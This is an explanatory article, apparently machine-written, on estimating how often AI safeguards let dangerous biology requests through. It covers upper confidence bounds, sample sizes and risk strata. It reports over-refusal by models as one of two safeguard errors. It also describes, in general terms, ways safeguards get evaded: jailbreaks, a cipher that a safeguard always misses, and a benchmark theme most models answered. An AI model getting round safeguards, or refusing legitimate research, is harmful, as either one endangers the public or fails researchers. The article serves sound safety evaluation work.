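# Upper confidence bounds on unsafe-pass rates in the highest-risk stratum, and the sample sizes they require

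## The two errors of a safeguard and the sample that tests it

A safeguard on an AI system is anything that determines whether a request gets an answer. Developers usually build part of it into the model by training the model to decline certain requests. Another part consists of classifiers, separate programs that score the user's request, the model's reply, or both, and stop the exchange when the score crosses a threshold. Rules about who may use which version of a system are also safeguards, because they determine in advance whether some requests can be answered.

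Every safeguard makes two kinds of error, letting some dangerous requests through and turning some legitimate users away. For the most dangerous requests, a developer or regulator may want to state a maximum, for instance that no more than one in a hundred gets through. Nobody can test every possible request, so the evidence has to come from a sample, and the sample's size limits how much it can establish.

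Large developers combine several kinds of safeguard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the protections around its model GPT-6 Astra, lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, detection of misuse after the fact, a stricter boundary for accounts that look risky, and restricted access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions. Anthropic offers the same model weights under two names. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 blocks certain biology and cybersecurity tasks for general users, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations the company has vetted. The same model can therefore answer a question for one account and refuse it for another, so a test result applies only to the system configuration and kind of user tested.

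An error rate is also a property of the whole assembly of safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, stacked seven safeguards around open-weight models. They calculated an expected false-refusal rate of 0.60 from the results of each safeguard on its own, but the assembled stack had a rate of 0.83. No company would deploy a stack that wrongly refuses so many requests, but the gap is a good reason to test the whole stack rather than calculate its error rate from tests of the parts.

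### Four outcomes, two of them errors

A request is hazardous or harmless, and the system answers it or blocks it. In a hypothetical trial run, the developer of a biology assistant, a language model for laboratory scientists, sends it 400 hazardous requests and 2,000 harmless ones, each once.

| | Answered | Blocked or refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous request | 2 (unsafe passes) | 398 (correct blocks) | 400 |
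| Harmless request | 1,992 (correct answers) | 8 (false refusals) | 2,000 |

An **unsafe pass** is a hazardous request that gets a harmful answer although the safeguard should have stopped it. A **false refusal** is a harmless request from a legitimate user that any part of the system blocks or refuses. Each error has its own row and so its own denominator. The assistant's observed rates are 2 unsafe passes in 400 hazardous requests, or 0.5%, and 8 false refusals in 2,000 harmless requests, or 0.4%.

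Merging the rows hides how many of the mistakes were unsafe passes. *SafeCoT* (2025), a study of models that read images as well as text, reports the rates for each row along with an overall accuracy, which is all correct decisions divided by all requests. By this measure, the assistant's accuracy is 2,390 in 2,400, or 99.6%. If all ten mistakes had been unsafe passes, the accuracy would still be 99.6%, but the observed unsafe-pass rate would be 2.5% instead of 0.5%.

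Neither the unsafe-pass rate nor the false-refusal rate is enough on its own to judge a safeguard. A model that refuses everything has no unsafe passes, which is the central complaint of *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, a 2026 essay from the research programme TAIRC. A low false-refusal rate can likewise result from a filter being permissive. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), the filter Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts and JBShield rejected only one, which the paper attributes to JBShield's more permissive detection rule.

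Some responses are hard to classify as either blocks or unsafe passes. A reply to a hazardous request may contain no refusal but still be useless for doing harm, and the definition above counts it as a block. Other replies hedge and then help, which a plain count of refusals misses. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in nine of 18 leading models on the riskiest prompts in *RefusalBench*, a set of test prompts about protein design. Test runs can also break. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, reports indeterminate runs separately from both errors. *AgentGuardian* (2026), which enforces access rules on such agents, does not count a failure as a false rejection when the model's own faulty reasoning caused it.

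An internal flag is not a refusal either. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a first classifier that takes little compute passes about a tenth of traffic to a more thorough second one. A request that the second classifier clears has not been refused. Somebody has to write a rule that settles all such cases before the test begins. The judge is the person or model that applies this rule to decide whether a response counts as an unsafe pass or a refusal.

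### Other names for the two rates, and what they divide by

The **unsafe-pass rate** is the probability that a request drawn from a stated population of hazardous requests ends in an unsafe pass. Few papers use the term. Research on classifiers uses "false negative" or "miss", and "false positive" for a harmless request that the classifier flags; *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) is a typical example. *AgentGuardian* borrows "false acceptance" and "false rejection" from access control. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses "false approved" and "false blocked", *BLINDSPOT* uses "unsafe completion" and "over-refusal", and *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses "over-refusal" and "under-refusal". Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a "harmless response rate" on harmful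 requests, which is roughly 100% minus the unsafe-pass rate.

The term "false admission" is misleading because it suggests that a hazard was let in. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) studies a procedure that looks for faults in a simulated system, and uses the term for cases where the procedure finds a fault in a healthy component. This is a false alarm, the counterpart of a false refusal.

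Differences in the denominator make rates harder to compare than differences in name do. The most common measure in red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this is usually the share of goals reached rather than the share of attacks that succeed. A goal is the harmful request that the attacker starts from, and studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. In one published comparison they examine, one method got a single response per goal and the other got the best of 392. A request that succeeds once in a hundred single attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. Both kinds of rate are legitimate, but only the single-attempt rate is comparable with the assistant's 2 in 400.

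Prompts and responses are easy to confuse in the same way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines the model card of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reports four bad cases among 328 prompts. The testers drew five responses to each prompt and so scored 1,640 responses, but the card does not give the number of bad ones. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what a user of the system encounters. Kaur's broader point is that a "harm rate", the paper's term, depends on the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule and the sampling as well as on the model.

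Cunningham and colleagues report 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 red-team queries to an older version of their system. Each vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions, and the denominator includes every query the testers sent, even those from failed experiments. The resulting figure, about 0.019 per thousand queries, partly reflects how long attackers had to search and is not an unsafe-pass rate of 0.0019%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), on the control of tool use by language models, counts items that break a rule and still get through, as a share of all items in the class, including legitimate ones. On that definition, a class with few violations has a low rate even when the safeguard stops none of them.

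The false-refusal rate depends on which harmless requests are in the denominator. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% of all production traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with biology or chemistry. The rate can be much higher for a chemist. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the predecessor system, reports classifiers that wrongly flagged 1.5% of one set of chemistry questions and 26% of a harder set.

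### Why the observed rate is not the true rate

The assistant's observed unsafe-pass rate of 0.5% comes from 400 particular requests. Its true unsafe-pass rate is the share of unsafe passes it would produce over the whole population those requests came from. In the statistical terms Chouldechova and colleagues use, the observed rate is an estimate and the true rate is the estimand.

If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 400 requests would contain four unsafe passes on average, but any one sample might contain two, three, or seven, depending on which requests it included. Two would not be unusual. If the developer repeated the test with 400 new requests, five unsafe passes would not be surprising either, and the reported rate would be 1.25% even though the assistant had not changed.

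The model is a second source of chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, varying the random seed and the amount of randomness. A single response disagreed with the majority of the 20 for about 7.5% of prompts.

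A test with no failures is stronger evidence of a low failure rate when the sample is larger. Suppose the biology assistant had no unsafe passes in 50 hazardous requests, and another product had none in 5,000. Both have an observed rate of zero. But a system with a true unsafe-pass rate of 1% would get through 50 requests without a failure more often than not, so the first result is only weak evidence against that rate. Over 5,000 requests, the same system should fail about 50 times and would almost never have no failures. The second result therefore rules out a 1% rate for all practical purposes, provided the 5,000 requests were not near-copies of one another.

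Even fairly large samples provide little evidence about rarer failures. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of one in a thousand would show no harm in 250 prompts 78% of the time, and no harm in 5,000 prompts less than 1% of the time. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a related caution to it that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. A larger sample from the same setting would not resolve that concern.

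### A ceiling on one side

Instead of "no failures", a developer can report a ceiling on the true rate. An **upper confidence bound** is a number computed from the test by a rule that puts it at or above the true rate in at least a stated share of repeated tests, called the **confidence level**. At 95%, the rule gives too low a ceiling in at most one test out of twenty. This guarantee applies to the rule over many uses, so it does not mean, as people often assume, that this particular assistant has a 95% chance of being safe enough.

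The upper bound falls as the sample grows, even when no errors are found. In Kaur's paper, no harms in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, and no harms in 2,100 gives 0.14%. Zhu and Chang found no false alarms among 20 components and reported a bound of 13.9%, under the heading "Safety is an upper bound, not a zero count". The same method works equally well for the other error, blocking harmless requests. *BACGUARD* (2026) reports that its guard against unauthorised access to web applications blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests, giving a false-positive rate of at most 0.22% at 95% confidence.

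The bound is one-sided because the claim only sets a maximum. A developer who promises that no more than 1% of the most dangerous requests get through breaks the promise if the true rate is 3%, and keeps it if the true rate is 0.01%. A two-sided interval, the kind that usually follows a "plus or minus", also guards against the assistant being safer than stated, which is unnecessary here. It splits its 5% allowance for error between the two ends, which raises the upper end. Zhu and Chang give both kinds for a count of 0 in 20. For false alarms, the one-sided bound is 13.9%; for another check, the two-sided 95% interval reaches 16.8%. If a report gives only "the 95% upper limit", readers can't tell which kind it is.

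### What the developer declares before the test

Before the real test of the biology assistant, its developer has to put three things in writing.

The **highest-risk stratum** is the class of requests, defined before the test, whose unsafe passes would do the most harm. For the assistant, this will be some set of requests about dangerous pathogens and toxins. A rate averaged over all biology requests would mostly reflect harmless ones. The stratum's boundary is hard to draw because hazard in biology often depends on a detail. Weidener and colleagues built their prompts in sets of three that pose the same design task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one from a toxin or a tightly regulated pathogen.

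The developer then declares the **limit**, the largest unsafe-pass rate it will accept in the stratum, and the confidence level. The assistant's limit is 1% at 95% confidence. When the developer declares the limit matters as much as its value. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening layer for genome-design work, refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which gives an upper bound of 1.03% on its refusal rate if the plans count as independent. That bound is just above a 1% ceiling but well below the 3% threshold in the project's own certificate. If the developers had chosen the threshold after seeing the data, a reader could not tell whether it was a demanding standard or one chosen to fit the result. Zhu and Chang fixed their 20% tolerance in advance for this reason, and described it as a choice for that experiment, not a general standard.

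The last is the **false-refusal tolerance**, the largest false-refusal rate that the developer or regulator has declared acceptable before the test. The assistant's tolerance is 0.5%. Without it, the developer could meet any limit on unsafe passes by blocking more. Weidener and colleagues note that when scientists run a language model inside an automated chain of design steps, a refusal stops the chain. The TAIRC essay likewise recommends that public bodies set both a hard limit on severe harm and a separate tolerance for false refusals when they buy such systems.

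Assuming all 400 hazardous requests came from the highest-risk stratum, the assistant's observed rates in the trial run were within both declared values, at 0.5% against a limit of 1% and 0.4% against a tolerance of 0.5%. But the limit applies to the upper confidence bound, which is higher than the observed rate.

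## Which requests belong to the highest-risk stratum

Comparing the trial run with the 1% limit made sense only if all 400 hazardous requests belonged to the highest-risk stratum. Developers often test with a much broader mix. Suppose the developer sends the assistant 10,000 hazardous requests, ranging from mildly to extremely dangerous. Only 200 are in the highest-risk stratum, and all ten unsafe passes occur among those 200. The unsafe-pass rate is then 0.1% across all 10,000 requests, a tenth of the limit, but 5% in the highest-risk stratum, five times the limit.

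A larger test does not solve this problem. The upper confidence bound on the pooled rate, about 0.17%, is precise, but it bounds the wrong rate. The developer could halve the pooled rate by adding 10,000 mild requests that the assistant handles correctly, even if it still failed just as often on the dangerous ones.

Real results from *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a refusal benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, show a similar pattern. *BioTIER* ran each prompt ten times and counted it as wrongly answered if the model refused it six times or fewer. By that count, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly answered 22 of 398 risky prompts, or 5.5%. Ten of the 22 came from a single theme of only 12 prompts, identified only as CA-1 for safety. The model therefore wrongly answered 83% of the prompts in that theme and about 3% of the rest. Twelve prompts give only a rough figure,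 but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide.

### The tiers of a biological benchmark

BioTIER sorts its 542 prompts into tiers according to who should get an answer.

| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance (CA) | 249 | Narrow, highest-risk topics, such as evading the screening of DNA orders | Nobody, except specially vetted people who test safeguards |
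| Biomedical DURC (BD) | 149 | "Dual-use research of concern": methods that scientists need and others could misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology (RB) | 144 | Harmless biology, including 60 prompts that come close to risky topics | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of CA and BD prompts. These figures are useful for comparing models available to the general public, who should not get answers in either tier. But they pool the two tiers, so a developer with a limit on catastrophic requests would need the CA results separately.

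### Where to draw the boundary

One of BioTIER's published examples shows how much the choice of criterion matters. A scientist writes that a biosafety committee has flagged a vaccine project involving the 1918 influenza virus, and asks for help rewriting the section that justifies the work. BioTIER places this request in BD.

The name of a pathogen is a poor guide to what an answer would make possible, even though the request about the 1918 virus looks top-risk by severity of harm because that virus caused one of the deadliest pandemics on record. BioTIER has 174 prompts about Select Agents, its label for pathogens and toxins on official control lists. Of these, 92 are in BD and 82 are in CA. A rule that put every Select Agent prompt in the top stratum would promote the 92 BD prompts and leave out 167 of the 249 CA prompts.

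The request ranks lower on **specificity of the information**, because a good reply would be a few paragraphs of justification with no laboratory methods. Specificity has to be judged by the answer, because the wording of a request can be misleading. Another BD prompt asks a vague, one-sentence question about how to isolate virus from bat droppings, but a full answer would be a protocol. Text without technical detail can also help an attacker. BioTIER has a theme for biosafety paperwork because a convincing document could help someone obtain controlled materials.

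**Type of user** also affects whether a request belongs to the highest-risk stratum. A virologist at a university may need this help routinely, while someone with no laboratory could use it to deceive a committee, and the assistant receives the same text from both. The criterion therefore works only where the developer verifies its users. Marshall and colleagues point out that users can share credentials and that verifying identity does not establish intent. Where verification does work, the judge may count an answer to an anonymous user as an unsafe pass, but counts refusing a verified researcher the same answer as a false refusal.

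**Deployment configuration** means the version of the system that receives the request, including its settings, tools and safeguards. The general-access assistant should refuse the 1918 request, but a version for vetted researchers should answer it. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends that developers report on the adequacy of safeguards for each major configuration instead of once per model. It also recommends giving false-positive rates on harmless prompts and breaking results down by category of biological risk. That breakdown would have exposed the 5% rate in the pooled example.

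A configuration can change without a new model release. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models in July 2026, with the same prompts and grading, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% and GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* (2026) attributes the rise to refusals that Google had introduced in the model's API. A test report should therefore give the date as well as the version. In its principles for assessing models, SecureBio says that it tests pre-release versions as close as possible to the deployed configuration. It also asks for versions without safety filters, but those show what the underlying model could do if the safeguards failed, not how often they fail.

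The biology assistant's developer combines all four criteria. A request belongs to its highest-risk stratum if an ordinary account sends it to the general-access version and a full answer would give technical help with making, enhancing or releasing a pathogen or toxin capable of causing mass casualties. The 1918 request falls into the next stratum down. Setting a limit for that stratum too would require a larger test, because each additional claim adds another chance of error. Experts assign each request to a stratum before the test, so that nobody can move a failure into a lower-risk stratum afterwards.

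### Milder requests with a top-risk label

Some requests will still be assigned to the wrong stratum. Although BioTIER's prompts went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus to be included, Marshall and colleagues warn that judgements about risk thresholds are subjective. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a study of the criteria for harmfulness in red-teaming papers, notes that people can judge the same content differently across languages and cultures.

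The effect of a wrong label on the estimate depends on how the judge scores answers. In the biology assistant's test, an unsafe pass requires a harmful answer, so a harmless request adds to the denominator but never to the numerator. If a quarter of the test requests are harmless, the observed rate will average three quarters of the true rate, and an assistant with a true rate of 1.2% will average 0.9% on the test. To support the 1% limit, the developer would need an upper confidence bound of at most 0.75% from that sample. Requests that are dangerous, but less so than their label indicates, pull the estimate toward their own unsafe-pass rate.

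Mislabelled harmless requests instead raise the observed unsafe-pass rate if the judge counts any substantive answer as a failure, as BioTIER's graders do for CA and BD prompts. The assistant should answer these requests, so each one counts as a failure. Four such requests in a sample of 400 would give a flawless assistant an observed rate of 1%, and the limit is low enough for an error of that size to change the result.

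Of the 52 models, 36 answered all 12 prompts in the CA-1 theme. Marshall and colleagues regard this as a blind spot in the models' safeguards, which seems the likelier explanation for models that refuse almost everything else in the tier. But some developers may consider the topic less dangerous than BioTIER's experts do, and so disagree with its label. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing the topic.

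### Lists, samples and hand-written sets

Even with perfect labels, how far a result generalises depends on where the requests came from.

A regulator might publish a list of 300 requests that no biology assistant may answer. If the developer tests all 300, the choice of requests adds no sampling error. The only remaining randomness is in the model's replies, and repeated runs can average that out. The result applies only to those 300 requests. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this "benchmark accuracy" and distinguishes it from "generalized accuracy", meaning performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of questions, and two models can differ significantly on the list but not in general. Developers can also train on a published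 list. SecureBio withholds some BioTIER prompts to detect this.

An upper confidence bound computed from a random sample applies to the whole set of requests from which the sample was drawn. Suppose reviewers have assigned 30,000 of last year's requests to the highest-risk stratum, and the developer draws 400 of them at random. Each of the 30,000 had the same chance of selection, so the bound applies to the unsafe-pass rate among all of them. Applying it to next year's requests, or to requests the reviewers never saw, requires a further assumption.

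Most biological test sets are not samples from a defined population of prompts. For BioTIER, fifteen experts with doctorates wrote prompts by hand, looked for gaps in the coverage, and wrote more prompts to fill them. That is a good way to look for weaknesses, but it does not sample from a population, so it is unclear what a confidence bound would refer to. The population could be defined as all the prompts the same experts might have written under the same instructions, but it would be hypothetical, and its mix of themes would reflect the experts' choices about coverage.

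The mix of requests can greatly change the unsafe-pass rate. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly answered 18 of the 249 CA prompts, or about 7%. Only 12 of the 249 concern CA-1. If half of all real requests in the tier concerned CA-1, and the model performed as it did on each part of the benchmark, it would wrongly answer about 43% of the tier's requests.

### From test requests to real ones

Kaur makes the general version of this point with two distributions. Q is the distribution that the test requests come from, and P is the distribution of requests in deployment. For the biology assistant, both cover only the highest-risk stratum. Step by step, the argument is:

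1. The unsafe-pass rate under Q is the average chance of an unsafe pass over requests drawn from Q.
2. Zero failures in a number of independent draws from Q put an upper bound on that average.
3. A low average under Q is compatible with the safeguard failing every time on some region A of possible requests, provided that Q rarely produces requests from A.
4. The test provides no information about how often P produces requests from A. The share could be close to 100%.
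5. The unsafe-pass rate under P is at least that share. A test with no failures therefore puts no upper bound on it, unless some further assumption links P to Q.

Suppose the assistant answers every hazardous request written in a certain cipher, and one in a thousand requests under Q uses the cipher. A test of 400 requests would contain no requests in the cipher 67% of the time. If 60% of the dangerous requests in deployment used it, the unsafe-pass rate for dangerous requests in deployment would be at least 60%.

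The reasoning is valid, so a developer who rejects the conclusion has to argue that such a region is unlikely to exist or that real users would rarely find it. That would be reasonable if failures were accidents, but it is much less reasonable for attacks, because people who find a way round a safeguard tend to reuse and share it, which moves P toward the region where the safeguard fails. The kinds of request that a benchmark omits are obvious places to look for such regions. BioTIER, for example, omits jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get round safeguards), languages other than English, and conversations of more than one turn.

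The strongest linking assumption is that P and Q are identical. A weaker one is that no kind of request is more than *c* times as common under P as under Q, in which case the unsafe-pass rate under P is at most *c* times the rate under Q. With *c* = 5, the developer would have to show a rate of at most 0.2% in the test to claim at most 1% in deployment. In the cipher example, *c* is at least 600, so no feasible test could show a low enough rate.

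### How far public benchmarks are from real use

Kaur also tried to measure the gap by comparing two public collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of chatbot conversations. She measured similarity in two ways, by the distinctive words that texts share and by numerical representations of their meaning produced by a neural network. Benchmark prompts had a similarity to one another of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning, but their similarity to the user queries was 0.057 and 0.055.

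She cautions that the queries are a sample of ordinary use rather than attacks, so a benchmark could differ greatly from them and still be close to real attacks, as its designers intend. For the highest-risk stratum, this caveat removes most of the finding's relevance, since nobody expects requests for help with a biological weapon to resemble everyday questions.

Kaur also measured distances between whole collections and found that AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the user queries. They can't both be close to real attack traffic, at least in wording and topic. It is less certain that this matters for a failure rate, because a safeguard may respond the same way to requests that look very different. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question, and she considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

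### Ways to supply the missing link

A developer whose product is already in use can sample real traffic. The developer could draw at random from the requests that its classifiers flagged as dangerous, have experts pick out those in the highest-risk stratum, and run them through the current system. Q would then at least come from the same traffic as P. But requests that the classifiers miss never enter the flagged pool, and these are the most likely to be unsafe passes. If the same classifier did both the flagging and the blocking, the sample would contain no unsafe passes, whatever the true rate. Flagging with a separate, far more sensitive classifier would reduce this bias, as would having people review a random sample of unflagged traffic.

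Before release there is no traffic, so developers have to rely on requests that experts write to cover a threat model, which describes who might do harm and how. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) requires a threat model to specify the actor, the deployment environment and the pathway to harm. Chouldechova and colleagues define the threat model statistically, with an explicit distribution over harmful goals, the criteria for a successful attack, and the conditions under which attackers work. The test then estimates the unsafe-pass rate for that distribution. Because the distribution is stated, critics can dispute it.

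Testing each theme separately makes the declared distribution matter less, because if the unsafe-pass rate is below 1% in every theme, it is below 1% in any mixture of them. This requires many more prompts, since each theme needs a sample large enough to support its own bound, and 12 prompts are far too few. It also misses any theme that the experts didn't think of.

The most demanding approach is to test the worst case. If the strongest attack produces unsafe passes on no more than 1% of requests, weaker attacks will do no better, and the developer doesn't need to know which attacks people will use. But testers only know the strongest attack they have found so far. Such tests also yield fewer trials than they seem to, because, as Kaur points out, an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different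 operator or random seed and carrying nothing over.

The biology assistant has not been released, so its developer has experts write a large pool of requests for each theme in a declared threat model. The developer then fixes each theme's share of the test, draws requests at random within themes, and applies known jailbreaks to a stated proportion of them. The 1% limit applies to the general-access version's unsafe-pass rate on this declared mix. After release, the developer can sample real traffic to check whether the mix was realistic.

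## The upper confidence bound when few or no failures are seen

Suppose the biology assistant's developer draws 299 requests at random from the declared mix, sends each one once to the general-access version, and gets no unsafe passes. The true unsafe-pass rate is probably still above zero, so the developer needs an upper bound on it. How low that bound can be depends on how likely a less safe assistant would be to get the same result by chance.

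### The bound after a clean test

The calculation treats each request as an independent trial, which means that its outcome carries no information about any other outcome, given the true rate. It has four steps:

1. If the true unsafe-pass rate is p, a single trial is clean with probability 1 − p.
2. All n trials are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. For 299 trials, this is 74% if p is 0.1%, 22% if p is 0.5%, just under 5% if p is 1%, and 0.2% if p is 2%.
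3. The probability falls steadily as p rises, so it equals 5% at exactly one rate. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking the nth root gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n).
4. The upper confidence bound at 95% is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 299 clean trials it is 0.997%.

The upper bound is 0.997%, just under the 1% limit. It is too low only if the true rate is higher, and an assistant with a higher rate would get through all 299 requests without a failure less than 5% of the time.

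Taking logarithms in step 3 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This is the **rule of three**, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published for doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, quote them as saying that if none of n patients shows the event, "the chance of this event is at most three in n", with 95% confidence. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples, repeated by Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, include a surgeon's perfect record, a vaccine trial with no major side effects, and an airline that has never had a fatality. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 article, recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed zero mortality in their operations.

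The rule of three, 3/n, always gives a slightly higher bound than the exact formula. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Browne puts the excess at 7.8% of the exact bound for 20 trials and a little over 2% for 80. He suggests 3/(n + 1.7), which is accurate to about 1% from three trials upward. For 299 trials the difference is tiny, but it can decide whether the bound meets a 1% limit, because 3/299 is 1.003% and the exact bound is 0.997%. The rule of three is useful for mental arithmetic, but a pass or fail should depend on the exact formula.

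Browne's letter mistakenly gives the exact formula with 0.95 in place of 0.05, an error that Winkler's published reply corrects. With 0.95, the formula gives the failure rate at which a clean test has a 95% chance, rather than a 5% chance. For 299 clean trials, it would give 0.017%, which is nearly 60 times too low.

### The bound when the test finds failures

The same reasoning works for any number of unsafe passes. If the test finds k of them, the bound is the rate p at which n trials would produce k or fewer with probability 5%. The binomial distribution gives the probability of exactly i failures:

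C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The bound is the value of p at which the sum of these probabilities from i = 0 to i = k equals 0.05. When k is 0, the only term is (1 − p)^n, which gives the formula above.

Clopper and Pearson (1934) introduced this method in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*. They noted that a single estimate is of little use without a measure of its reliability, traditionally a standard error or something similar. They instead gave limits on the proportion, with charts for reading off the limits and for planning sample sizes. Statisticians call these limits "exact" because they are based on the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation to it.

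Software has replaced the charts, because the bound is a quantile of the beta distribution, a family of probability curves on the range from 0 to 1:

upper bound = BetaInv(0.95; k + 1, n − k)

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses this form to bound a language model's error rate on the questions that a filter allows it to answer. The beta distribution applies because a trial that fails with probability p is equivalent to drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and counting a failure if the number is below p. A test of n trials has k or fewer failures exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest number is at least p, and that number follows the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

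The table gives the one-sided 95% bound for four sizes of test.

| Unsafe passes found | 100 trials | 299 trials | 1,000 trials | 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95% | 1.00% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.66% | 1.58% | 0.47% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.16% | 2.09% | 0.63% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 10.23% | 3.48% | 1.05% | 0.35% |

A single unsafe pass raises the bound by more than half compared with none. In a test of 299 requests, it raises the bound from just under the limit to well over it, even though the observed rate is only 0.33%.

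In the trial run, the assistant had 2 unsafe passes in 400 requests. The upper bound is 1.57%, so the run does not show that the unsafe-pass rate is within the 1% limit, although the observed rate was 0.5%. Five unsafe passes in 1,000 requests would have given the same observed rate with a bound of 1.05%.

### What the 95% refers to

Clopper and Pearson defined confidence as the share of repeated samples in which the limits contain the true proportion, which can differ greatly from the probability that a particular result is right. Suppose 1,000 developers each test an assistant with a true unsafe-pass rate of 1.1% on 299 requests. About 37 of them get a clean result and report an upper bound of 0.997%, which is too low. The other 963 find at least one unsafe pass and report a bound of 1.58% or more, which is correct. The bounds are therefore correct in about 96% of the tests, as intended,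 but in none of the tests that came out clean. If the 1,000 assistants had a true rate of 0.1% instead, about 741 would get a clean result, and all of their bounds would be correct. The probability that an assistant with a clean result meets the limit therefore depends on the mix of true rates among the assistants developers submit, which can't be learned from 299 requests to one assistant.

Specialists also misstate what confidence means in this calculation, where the true rate is fixed and only the sample varies. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses the zero-failure formula to plan tests of software that estimates the age of shop customers. It defines confidence as a lower bound on the probability that the statement about reliability is correct. GraphPad's statistics software manual page, *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the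 numerator is zero*, similarly describes a 2.5% chance that the true proportion is below the lower limit.

GraphPad's page does warn against confusing one-sided and two-sided confidence levels. After a test with no failures, the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is zero, which can't be too high. Only the 2.5% allowance for error at the upper end remains, so the interval gives 97.5% confidence. For zero failures in 299, the upper end is 1.23%, while the one-sided 95% bound is 0.997%. A developer who relied on a program's default interval would conclude that the assistant had missed a limit it met.

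The opposite mistake, reading a 90% bound as a 95% bound, makes a system look safer than the test shows. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) study when a simple model can stand in for a complex one. They give a bound of 0.76% for no failures in 300 trials and state that it is a 90% bound. The 95% bound for the same result is 0.99%, so a reader who took 0.76% as the 95% bound would be using a figure about a quarter too low.

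People also use the bound as if it were an estimate of the rate. In *The First Positive*, Winkler and colleagues discuss the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. Using the rule-of-three bound, 3 in 13,000, as the test's false-positive rate gives a 1.7% chance that she had it. Using their average estimate of that rate, 1 in 14,000, gives 5.3%. The bound therefore understated her chance of having the disorder, even though a higher error rate looked cautious. Likewise, a regulator who multiplies the assistant's 1% bound by the number of hazardous requests expected next year gets a pessimistic ceiling on unsafe passes rather than a forecast.

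The guarantee also assumes that the developer reports the result whatever it is. If the developer tests ten versions of the assistant, each with a true rate of 1%, on separate sets of 299 requests, each version has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. The chance that at least one of the ten shows none is about 40%, and the developer could announce only that result. Dong and Shinnou face a similar problem when they choose among several settings of their filter, and they divide the permitted error by the number of settings. With ten versions, each bound would need 99.5% confidence, and zero failures in 299 requests would give an upper bound of 1.76%.

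### Other methods applied to the same result

Zero unsafe passes in 299 trials can produce very different bounds.

| Method | Upper bound | What the 95% means |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.00% | Right in at least 95% of tests, whatever the true rate |
| Wilson | 0.90% | Right in roughly 95% of tests, sometimes fewer |
| Hoeffding | 7.08% | Right in at least 95% of tests, even for graded scores |
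| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.64% | 95% probability, if one accepts the prior |
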